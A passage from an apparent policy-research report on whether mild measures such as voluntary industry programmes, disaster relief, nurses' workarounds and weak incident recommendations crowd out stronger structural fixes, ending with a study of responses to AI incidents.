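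An industry facing regulation can choose a milder measure to avoid a stronger one, which is called *pre-emption*. Unlike anyone in the discussion of the default and the tax so far, the industry has a stake in whether the milder measure weakens support for the stronger one.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms limit their own behaviour beyond what the law requires, weaken support for stricter laws. In their experiments, voters, environmental activists and government officials received information about such programmes. The proposed laws included a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The result for activists is the most surprising, since they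 have both the motive and the knowledge to recognise a weak programme.

How much an industry programme weakened support for regulation depended on how many firms joined. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported that the effect appeared only when nearly all the companies in an industry took part. In the published article, they claim only that it was strongest when all of them did. Either way, a programme gives an industry much less protection from regulation if many firms stay out.

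Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) describes self-regulation as a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that firms are solving the problem themselves, so pushing for onerous rules is unnecessary. One of his examples is stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading and may prevent a government tax.

In the residual-risk example, a redesign was no longer worth its cost once a quick fix had removed more than 37.5% of the loss. If the redesign is instead a law, and the effort supporters put into campaigning for it and enforcing it takes the place of that cost, the industry has a reason to remove 38% of the harm and then stop. This leaves $6.2 million of harm a year, compared with $2 million under the law alone.

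The supporters are still better off, because the law would have cost them $7 million a year ($2 million in harm and $5 million in effort). They can lose if they overestimate the programme, as the company in the original example did with its quick fix. Here, though, an industry that wants to avoid regulation gains from the mistake and has a reason to encourage it.

The need for nearly every firm to join is a problem for the industry too. Suppose that a law would cost each of ten firms $3 million, that joining a voluntary programme costs $1 million, and that the programme prevents the law only if all ten join. A firm that expects the other nine to join saves $2 million by joining. A firm that doubts that they all will should stay out, since it could end up paying for both the programme and the law. If nine firms are enough, each would prefer to be the one that stays out and avoids the law for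 free. Pre-emption should therefore be easier in an industry with few firms, or with a trade association that can hold its members to an agreement.

### What the threat of regulation changes

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a model that also accounts for timing. At any moment, a firm can permanently restrict its own behaviour, a regulator can impose regulation, and an activist can start a boycott, which is costly to run and can be called off later.

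When there is no active regulator, the firm adopts voluntary restrictions to prevent or end a boycott, and this private pressure helps the activist and hurts the firm. When there is an active regulator, the firm adopts them to prevent regulation, which leaves the activist worse off and the firm better off than if private pressure were impossible. The same voluntary programme can therefore be an improvement in a country whose government would never have acted and a loss in one whose government was about to act.

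The possibility of self-regulation also saves administrative costs but leads to delay. A regulator has a reason to wait if it thinks a firm may act by itself, and the firm has less reason to hurry if it expects the regulator to wait. In the metal-shop example, the quick fix reduced total injuries only if it delayed the redesign by less than about a year and a half. A similar comparison applies here, but the delay can begin before the firm has done anything.

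LSE's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), an article about the model, gives two cases. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over its plan to sink an old oil storage tank, Brent Spar, in the Atlantic. Governments had supported the plan, but sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the boycott succeeded. Campaigners also boycotted Nestlé for more than a decade over how it marketed infant formula, with little success until regulators in many places stepped in. The article attributes the difference to competition, because drivers can easily buy petrol elsewhere, while Nestlé dominated its markets. Two well-known cases fit many explanations, so they illustrate the model but do little to test it.

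### When a milder measure raises support

A voluntary programme could also increase support for a stronger measure. If a large company stops buying eggs from caged hens, its customers may decide that the problem is being solved, or they may conclude that cages are a real problem and that doing without them is affordable. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* sets out this question, using McDonald's as its example.

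Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies on whether company announcements about practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry weaken or strengthen public support for laws requiring those practices. They found that the announcements can increase support. The effect differed with people's political orientation, so an announcement may build support among some voters but not others. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when informing the public about a bill.

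This is evidence of crowding in, and it seems to contradict the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes. One possible explanation is that when only one company changes its practice, a law is still needed to change the others, but a law may look redundant once a whole industry has joined a programme. The voluntary measures also differed in strength relative to the law. In Dana and Nadler's studies, the company was already doing what the law would require, which showed that the standard was feasible. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the programme was much weaker than the law and offered a substitute for it.

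Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that some firms adopt costly standards to bring on tougher regulation, because it would raise their rivals' costs. They also cite work on regulators who demand more from firms that have shown they are willing to be green. A firm that expects either outcome would not treat voluntary action simply as a way to avoid regulation.

### How large and how lasting the effect is

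*How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) reviews research on whether promoting climate-friendly behaviour reduces support for climate policy. Many studies have found that it can, but the effects are often small, and Raimi argues that they are avoidable. A 2017 experiment by Werfel found the strongest crowding out among people who thought voluntary energy savings made enough progress towards climate goals. This fits the results on coverage and accurate information. People seem to withdraw support for the stronger measure when they believe the milder one is sufficient.

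Asking people to save energy to protect the environment can increase their support for environmental policy, while asking them to save energy to save money has either reduced that support or failed to raise it. Raimi suggests that people easily see that an action taken to protect the environment serves the same goal as an environmental law, but do not connect a lower electricity bill with such a law.

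The evidence is weaker for Raimi's advice to promote behaviours that resemble the desired policy. The advice rests partly on a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), which found that people who did one environmentally friendly thing were much more willing to do a second if the two were similar. In another experiment, promoting plastic recycling to students reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund. Yet the green default reduced support for the carbon tax because the two addressed the same problem, while the unrelated pension default had no such effect. Raimi even recommends the voluntary purchase of low-carbon electricity as a way to build support for a carbon tax, although this is close to what the green default achieves. Raimi notes that most of the research compares one behaviour with another, not a behaviour with a policy. Similar behaviours may reinforce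 a person's habits, but people can see two policies for the same problem as alternatives.

Some scientists have the same worry about geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, for instance by injecting cooling particles into the atmosphere. They fear that people who learn about it will be less willing to support cuts in emissions. Geoengineering is an unusually clear palliative response because it would reduce the consequences of emissions without reducing the emissions themselves. Raimi reports that telling people that geoengineering cannot solve climate change alone reduces or eliminates the effect on their support for cuts. The same remedy worked for the green default, and it costs almost nothing. However, it requires someone who has the figures and a reason to publish them, and a firm trying to pre-empt regulation has no such reason.

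### Road signs and the displacement of attention

Safety measures can also displace something more immediate than investment. *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2022) studied a Texas campaign that displayed the number of road deaths on electronic highway signs. The signs showed the number for one week each month, so the researchers could compare crashes in those weeks with crashes in other weeks.

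Crashes increased during campaign weeks by 1.52% within 5 km of a sign and by 1.35% over the 10 km after it. Those figures are averages over the whole week. Hall and Madsen estimated that actually displaying a message increased crashes by 4.5% over 10 km, which they compare to the effect of raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour.

They attribute the increase in crashes to distraction. In a summary published by the University of Geneva, they report that larger death counts on the signs led to larger increases in crashes, as one would expect if more alarming numbers distracted drivers more. According to the University of Minnesota, where Madsen works, the increase did not persist beyond the campaign weeks. If drivers had learned to be more careful, they should have had fewer crashes in the weeks that followed.

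The signs diverted drivers' attention from the road. This does not show that Texas spent less on safer junctions or better barriers because it had the signs, and the study was not designed to measure that. In the residual-risk model, the signs had a negative *q*, meaning that they increased the loss, which makes a structural fix more worthwhile. They would contribute to crowding out only if officials believed that the signs worked and postponed other work as a result. Such a belief could easily persist, because the signs were highly visible, their purpose was sensible, and it took a statistical study to find that they did harm.

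### From stated support to spending

The opinion experiments assign participants at random, so when support for a carbon tax falls from 70% to 55% with a default available, the default caused the drop, barring chance. But these are percentages of people who said they would adopt a tax in a hypothetical decision, and several things have to happen before a change in those answers affects government spending.

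First, the drop in support has to affect the decision. In a referendum, the fall from 61% to 43% in the fourth experiment would defeat the tax, but a fall from 70% to 55% would not. Legislatures decide most policies without a referendum, and they respond to lobbying, party discipline and budgets as well as to public opinion. Carbon taxes are rare even though majorities in several of these experiments supported one, so support in the surveys is a poor guide to whether a tax will pass.

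The harm from crowding out depends on how much the milder measure lowers the chance that the stronger one is adopted. Suppose a carbon tax would cut emissions by 100 units and a green default by 3. If the default lowers the chance of a tax from 5% to 3%, the expected loss is 2 units, and the default is still worth having. If it lowers the chance from 50% to 40%, the expected loss is 10 units, and the default does more harm than good. An opinion survey could show the same drop in support in both cases.

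The experiments also leave out competition for scarce resources. Participants could adopt both policies without paying for either, so the experiments could not measure the effects of a fixed budget or a shortage of engineers. Crowding out could therefore be larger in practice than in the surveys.

The effect could also be smaller in a real debate. Most participants in the default experiments were paid 50 cents for a survey that took about five minutes. Supporters of a carbon tax would have months to explain that a default achieves little, and one short explanation restored support in the sixth experiment. Voters might also notice that emissions had barely changed under the default and become more willing to accept a tax. A survey completed in one sitting cannot measure this kind of crowding in.

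### Opinion on AI self-regulation

Many AI developers already regulate themselves to some degree, so whether self-regulation could pre-empt a law depends partly on how the public views it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or technology firms in charge, and were national or international.

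Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but by only about a quarter as much. The preference for government authority came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents favoured government authority over self-regulation for AI used in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI used in the workplace. On a separate rating scale, they rated even the less popular options above the midpoint.

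The narrow gap suggests that many people would accept self-regulation as a form of AI governance, which is one condition for pre-emption. It does not show that self-regulation reduces their support for a law, because respondents chose between two arrangements that did not yet exist and the survey did not vary what firms had already done. Someone might prefer government authority in that comparison but still lose interest in a law after hearing that every major developer has adopted a safety programme.

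A test of crowding out would randomise who reads that news. One group would read only about the risks of advanced AI, another would also read that a single developer had begun to let outsiders test its models before release, and a third would read that all the leading developers had done so. Everyone would then say whether they supported a law requiring stricter tests. If the results for environmental programmes carry over, support should fall most in the third group. A rise in the second group would suggest that one developer's example had made the law seem feasible. A fourth group could read about the industry-wide programme along with an accurate account of what its tests miss, to see whether the account restores support for the law as it did for the carbon tax.

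## Election and budget data on relief and prevention

Natural disasters let researchers study votes and government spending as well as survey answers. Governments pay for relief after a disaster and for prevention before the next one, and voters then decide whether to keep them in office. Relief is palliative, since a cheque to a flooded household does not make the house less likely to flood again. Prevention is mostly structural, although official figures for prevention spending include items such as firefighter training, which helps people respond to a disaster but does not remove its cause.

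### What voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using data on 3,141 counties. They used a Census Bureau record of federal spending to identify the county and purpose of each payment. They classed programmes such as compensation for lost crops and grants for clearing debris as relief, and flood control, beach protection, hurricane planning and firefighter training as preparedness. For each county, they added up spending per person over the three years before each election, and they took damage figures from a database of natural disasters.

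They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with this spending, controlling for the damage, the party's previous result in the county, lasting differences between counties and the national swing. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

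Voters didn't reward even projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the explanation. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as debris removal, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters are indifferent to prevention or don't reward collective spending of any kind.

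Healy and Malhotra also found that a county received 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. They controlled for that earlier vote, but relief could still appear to win votes if a party sent it to places where it was already gaining support.

### How a dollar of preparedness came to be worth $15

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness achieves. Their calculation has four steps:

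1. When a county received 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles, its disaster damage in the next cycle was 0.105% lower.
2. National damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction is worth about $49.4 million.
3. One percent of national preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by this gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar, in a single cycle.
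4. The benefit continues in later cycles but shrinks. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the investment loses 6% of its effect each year and discounted future savings by 4% a year. Each cycle's benefit is then worth about a third less than the last, and the total comes to about $15.

The first step is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 0.19%, so the final figure ranges from about $3 to $27. Even the low end is well above the dollar spent. But the estimate is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project may achieve less if governments have already done the most urgent ones.

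The return also depends on where the money goes. *Ranking the wrong places* (Blando, 2026) tested an index the European Union publishes to show which areas are most vulnerable to disasters. In Italy, the ten provinces the index ranked as most vulnerable suffered 16% of later flood damage on average, compared with 20% for ten provinces chosen at random and 44% for the ten ranked highest on the public flood hazard map. Italy's actual prevention spending of €21.5 billion did no better than chance. A government that doubled its budget but kept choosing places this badly could not expect a return of $15 on each extra dollar.

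### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a model in which fully rational voters also produce underinvestment in prevention. In the model, prevention costs money now and brings benefits over time, and voters cannot see politicians' motives. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for the public, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more.

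Suppose that 80 of 100 incumbents are public-spirited and 20 want to steer prevention contracts to their friends. Voters see how much an incumbent spends but not why. Four of the public-spirited incumbents and eight of the self-serving ones launch a large levee programme. An incumbent who launches one therefore has a two-thirds chance of being self-serving, compared with one-fifth for a challenger from the same pool of politicians. By election day the levee is already paid for, so the vote affects only who governs next. Voters do better with the challenger, even if the levee was well worth building.

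The other 88 incumbents spend too little, and voters know it. Voters still re-elect all of them because only 12 of the 88, about 14%, are self-serving, so each is slightly less likely to be self-serving than a challenger.

Few public-spirited incumbents launch a large programme, because they see that voters would remove them from office for it. Self-serving incumbents are more willing to take that risk because they profit from the spending. A large programme therefore remains a sign of a self-serving incumbent, and voters remain right to distrust it.

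If this is why prevention is underfunded, telling voters that it saves money would not help, because they already know. Evidence about motives, such as an independent audit of the contracts, would be more useful. In this model, prevention would be just as underfunded if the government never paid any relief, so crowding out is not needed to explain the shortage of structural work.

### Surveys in which voters prefer prevention

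In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the idea that voters don't care about prevention. Their article, published in the *Journal of Politics* in April 2026, draws on surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

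People sometimes make up an opinion when a survey asks for one, so the researchers looked for signs that these preferences were real. Before mentioning either kind of spending, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Respondents also considered nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among those who had read both sets. For relief, the figures were 0.61 and 0.55. Counter-arguments lowered support for both by similar amounts, and prevention stayed well ahead.

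The researchers then described a governor seeking re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Increasing prevention spending won the governor 3.3 times as much support as increasing relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

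Gilens and colleagues looked up state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that were devoted to preparing for natural disasters. They found 12, of which 11 were referendums that legislatures had placed on general election ballots. Voters approved nine of these 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the evidence suggests only that prevention measures pass about as often as others. Legislatures may also have chosen favourable times for the votes, since some followed a disaster.

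Gilens and colleagues also reinterpret earlier studies, including Bechtel and Mannino's *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021), which asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stressed that this was significantly below half and looked for reasons why voters oppose such investment. Gilens and colleagues instead stress that it is close to half and far above the share the government spends on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino report that federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received about 3% of the total.

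In an experiment, Bechtel and Mannino also told some respondents that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. These respondents gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average among those who were not told. The information moved people slightly towards the structural measure, just as accurate information about the green default had restored support for a carbon tax. Having lived through a disaster made no consistent difference.

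Politicians may underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief based on the study, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. An official who believes this has little reason to fund prevention or publicise it once funded.

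### Whether the findings conflict

Voters could want prevention but fail to reward it because they don't see it. Gilens and colleagues told survey respondents what the governor had done, while the voters in Healy and Malhotra's data had to find out for themselves. Over three years before the 2000 election, federal preparedness spending came to $1.59 per person, while relief came to $34.50 and often arrived as a cheque. If voters noticed only the relief, the election data and the surveys could both be right.

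Some evidence suggests that visible prevention wins votes. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness projects that involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic presidential vote was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. They also found that larger preparedness projects, which should be easier to notice, won no more votes than smaller ones, but size is a poor measure of publicity and they had no data on media coverage. In a later article for the politics website Good Authority, Malhotra acknowledged that he and Healy had no direct evidence of why voters behave as they do.

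Publicity could also help show whether voters overlook prevention or distrust it. If they overlook it, publicising it should win votes, but if they notice it and suspect the motive, as in Gailmard and Patty's model, publicity should lose votes unless it also reassures them. The governor experiment favours the first explanation, and respondents in the same survey did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the experiment did not include an opponent questioning who had won the contracts. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with a clear explanation. The suspicious voters in the model would want much the same assurances.

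Voters can be less forgiving in real elections than in the experiment. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their districts. The change lasted and was associated with a loss of votes at the following elections. It occurred mainly among members with safe seats, who could best withstand the loss. But environmental regulation divides American voters by party much more than levees do, so politicians who support flood protection might not lose votes in the same way.

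Healy and Malhotra's conclusion that "voters seem interested only in the cure" therefore goes beyond their data. They have good evidence that preparedness won presidents no detectable votes. That is enough to weaken the incentive to fund it, whatever voters would prefer if they knew more.

### Whether relief takes money from prevention

Relief can win more votes than prevention without taking money from it, because a government can borrow to pay for relief or cut something unrelated. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, rewarding one task draws effort away from another only if the two compete.

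Healy and Malhotra's budget figures show little sign that relief took money from preparedness. Between the 1988 and 2000 elections, relief spending rose from $5.00 to $34.50 per person, while preparedness spending rose from $1.41 to $1.59. Preparedness spending fell to $0.53 before the 2004 election, but Healy and Malhotra attribute this to a shift towards preparing for terrorism. With grants to fire departments included, most of them related to terrorism, it rose to $3.55. Preparedness spending might have grown faster if relief had not increased, but a shortage of money probably did not hold it back. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, so an amount equal to 6.4% of the relief budget would have doubled preparedness spending.

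In the county data, when disaster damage rose by 1%, relief rose by 0.072% and preparedness rose by a statistically insignificant 0.009%. Preparedness therefore did not detectably fall as relief rose, but this is a weak test of crowding out. A disaster may increase demand for prevention while relief reduces it, and the two effects could cancel out.

Demand for prevention after a disaster can be strong, but it can also be brief. A year after Katrina, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, although experts had been warning about the state's levees before the hurricane. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, and some repairs had presumably been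 made by then, so the drop is not evidence that relief had satisfied people.

In Italy, Blando found that small repair works followed disasters but that the prevention programme did not shift towards the places hit. Similarly, preparedness in the United States barely responds to damage. Neither result shows what the government would have spent on prevention if it had paid no relief.

### Charity hazard

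Relief can also reduce prevention without taking money from the prevention budget. People who expect help after a disaster have less reason to protect themselves beforehand, an effect economists call *charity hazard*.

The residual-risk example, in which a company dropped a $5 million redesign after a quick fix halved its $10 million annual loss, also applies to a town deciding whether to build flood defences. If the national government promises to pay for half of any flood damage, the defences no longer save the town more than they cost. But relief only moves half the cost of the damage to taxpayers, whereas the company's quick fix prevented half the harm. The town and taxpayers together still lose $10 million a year, when defences would have reduced their combined costs to $7 million.

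Research on foreign aid provides some evidence that relief crowds out prevention. In *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Raschky and Schwindt analysed 5,089 major disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012 and concluded that past aid reduced recipients' incentive to take protective measures. But they inferred this from how often disasters occurred and how many people died, not from records of what governments spent on protection. Countries that receive a lot of aid may also have weaker governments or poorer housing, which would raise the death toll anyway. An earlier version, *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma*, noted that aid could in theory increase or decrease a country's preparations. It found that aid crowded out preparation for storms, but the results for floods and earthquakes were mixed.

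Other studies look at whether American households buy less flood insurance when they can expect federal help. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) uses data on insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011. A summary of the study, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?*, reports that raising the average grant in a ZIP code by $1,000 reduced the average person's demand for insurance there by up to $6,000, and that larger grants had a stronger effect.

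*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports the opposite. Counties where the federal government made payouts had 5.2% more flood insurance policies the following year. The results may differ because payouts follow floods, and people may buy insurance because of the flood itself. Kousky and colleagues used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of the grants from the circumstances that led to them, which makes their result somewhat more persuasive. Insurance is an imperfect measure of prevention because it pays for flood damage but doesn't prevent it, so a household that drops its policy has not necessarily done less to protect its home.

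Henkel, Kwon and Magontier found that politically motivated spending after disasters leaves more people living on hazard-prone coasts. In their economic model, current relief policies improve overall welfare but reduce national output. People respond to relief partly by exposing themselves to more danger, like the drivers and cyclists who take more risks when they feel protected. When more people live on the coast, a sea wall would prevent more damage, so relief can make prevention more valuable to the country while giving each town less reason to pay for it.

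## Audits of what organisations change after incidents

Researchers have studied what organisations change after particular failures by watching people at work and reading investigation reports, most often in hospitals. Budgets and election results, which show how much a government spends on prevention, don't show these changes.

### Workarounds on hospital wards

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, analysed 239 hours of observations of 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The nurses ran into 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as forgetting to give a patient his medication. The other 166 were problems that kept a nurse from carrying out a task, often missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information.

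Tucker and Edmondson call it *first-order problem solving* when a nurse gets whatever is missing and carries on, and *second-order problem solving* when the nurse also does something about the cause. One night nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen, so she walked to another unit and took some of theirs. The trip took a few minutes and cost almost nothing, but it left the other unit with less linen, and nobody responsible for the linen found out that the ward had run short.

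The nurses simply worked around 93% of the problems. Only 7% of their responses counted as second-order, even though just drawing someone's attention to the problem was enough to qualify. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which reviews this line of research, reports only one instance in which anyone changed the system to make the problem less likely to recur.

Twenty-six nurses is a small sample, but it was probably not biased towards bad hospitals, because the researchers found eight of the nine hospitals by looking for ones with a reputation for excellent nursing.

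Tucker and Edmondson found that the nurses were short of time and that many of the problems started in other departments, although the problems were not technically difficult and the nurses did not lack motivation. Workarounds could also be satisfying. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed this in interviews said they felt gratified when they found a way to keep caring for their patients.

Each nurse loses an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to avoidable failures, or about 7% of the working day. A single workaround takes only a few minutes, which may be less than it would take to persuade another department to change its routine. The hospital bears the loss from every recurrence on every shift, so it has much more to gain from a permanent fix than the nurse who would have to ask for one. The nurse is much like a company that bears only part of the loss from a hazard.

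### How strong the recommendations are

After a death or serious injury, many hospitals carry out a *root cause analysis*. A small team interviews the people involved, identifies what contributed to the event and recommends changes. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required these analyses since 1997. Because the recommendations are written down, outsiders can grade them.

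Several audits use a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs that ranks recommendations much as the hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures. Strong recommendations depend little on people changing their behaviour. One example is altering an electronic record so that only doctors above a certain rank can change the criteria for an emergency call. Medium recommendations revise policies or standardise how staff communicate, and weak ones rely on training or reminders.

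Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria between 2010 and 2015. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. Seventy-two per cent of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

A newer audit used the same scale and got similar results. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, sampled 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023, 100 each from Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland. These contained 1,006 recommendations, some with more than one grade. Of the grades, 6% were strong, 51% medium and 43% weak. Only 20% of the investigations made a strong recommendation, and 14% made no recommendations. The two audits sampled different places, so comparing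 them can't show whether Australian investigations got better or worse.

The pattern extends beyond Australia. In *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) reviewed research from several countries and found that fewer than 7% of recommendations might count as strong or aimed at the wider system. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* (2024), a study of a Finnish hospital, found that most proposals and actions were weak or vague, or lacked any specific step.

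In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 analyses that a large American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008, and sorted the proposed solutions by type instead of grading them. Only 106 of the analyses proposed solutions, 499 in total. (The abstract gives 731, but the text and the table of solutions use 499.) Training made up 20.0% of the solutions, process changes 19.6%, and reminders of existing policy 15.2%. Changes to the physical environment and to computer systems together made up only 9.4%.

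The same hospital analysed 25 cases in which staff had left an object, such as a surgical sponge, inside a patient. After one of them, the team concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective and that human error had played a part. It recommended emphasising the policy again at staff meetings. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events kept happening because the solutions were weak. *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* cites a survey in which most of the Dutch hospital executives responsible for patient safety reported recurring events and thought weak recommendations might be partly to blame.

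This explanation is plausible, but the recurrences are weak evidence for it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year and left an object behind in about three of them, or roughly one in 11,000. If a measure had cut that to one or two a year, ordinary variation could have hidden the improvement for several years. The evidence also lacks a comparison with a similar hospital that had chosen stronger solutions.

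### What the grades leave out

A grade is a prediction of how well a recommendation will work, based on its type, rather than a measurement of how many injuries it prevented. Liberati and colleagues criticise the hierarchy of controls for ignoring how well a measure fits the hazard, and that criticism therefore applies to these grades too.

The audits also grade investigators' recommendations, which hospitals may never carry out. They could overstate how much structural work takes place if expensive recommendations are the easiest to postpone, or understate it if managers redesign something without waiting for a recommendation.

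Hospitals do not investigate most of the harm their patients suffer. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department, examined harm to hospital patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals had failed to record half of the events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 48 recorded events with enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11. If those 48 were typical of recorded events, only about one harmful event in nine led to any change, and some of those changes were just staff training or closer monitoring.

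Audits that start from investigation reports miss every event that hospitals did not investigate, which on the same assumption is more than four in five. These events matter as much to the question of crowding out as the weak recommendations do, because a hospital that never recorded an injury had no quick fix that could take the place of a deeper one.

### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

AI developers have no equivalent of the hospital's standard investigation report, so researchers have mostly relied on press reports. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted to the AIAAIC repository before December 2024. Volunteers maintain the repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms.

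The four categories of response come from a random sample of 200 of the 671 incidents found to have tangible consequences, such as a refund, a redesign or a change of policy. Each category is defined by its goal. *Acknowledgement* makes the harm visible, *attribution* establishes who is responsible, *remedy* punishes the responsible party or compensates the victims, and *reform* is meant to prevent further harm. An incident could fall under several categories. In the full collection, 54% of incidents involved acknowledgement, 47% attribution, 15% remedy and 28% reform.

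| Goal | Action | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public outcry | 95 | 9.0% |
| Acknowledgement | Statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
| Attribution | Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Attribution | Start of a lawsuit | 176 | 16.6% |
| Remedy | Fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 10.8% |
| Remedy | Compensation | 65 | 6.1% |
| Reform | Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
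| Reform | Change to AI design or development | 112 | 10.6% |
| Reform | Discontinued product or feature | 47 | 4.4% |
| Reform | Change of law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |

AI companies made public statements after 489 incidents and changed a system's design or development after 109. The 28% figure for reform overstates how often anyone changed what had caused the harm. Design changes, discontinued products and new laws or policies account for at most 238 incidents, or 22%, even if none overlap. The rest of the 28% must come from removals and recalls, which Xiao and colleagues describe as limited because they can leave the underlying design unchanged.

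The four goals don't correspond exactly to palliative and structural responses. A design change can be palliative if it adds a safeguard that blocks some harmful outputs but leaves the model just as able to produce them. A fine counts as remedy but can be structural, like the citations in the metal shop.

### How reliable the AI counts are

Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, to analyse articles about 1,060 incidents because reading them all by hand would have taken too long. The model first listed who had done what in each incident. It then judged whether each of the ten actions had taken place and who had initiated it, citing evidence from the text.

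Three people checked the results on 200 cases, 20 for each action. They agreed with each other on the action 93% of the time. The model matched the human labels 87% of the time for actions and 79% for who had initiated them. For design changes, its accuracy was 80% (16 of 20 cases).

That is enough to show that statements are much more common than redesigns, but not to establish that the share of redesigns is 10.6%. The model classified 948 incidents as having no design change, and a test on 20 cases can't rule out that it missed a change in a tenth of them. That would add about 95 redesigns, nearly doubling their number.

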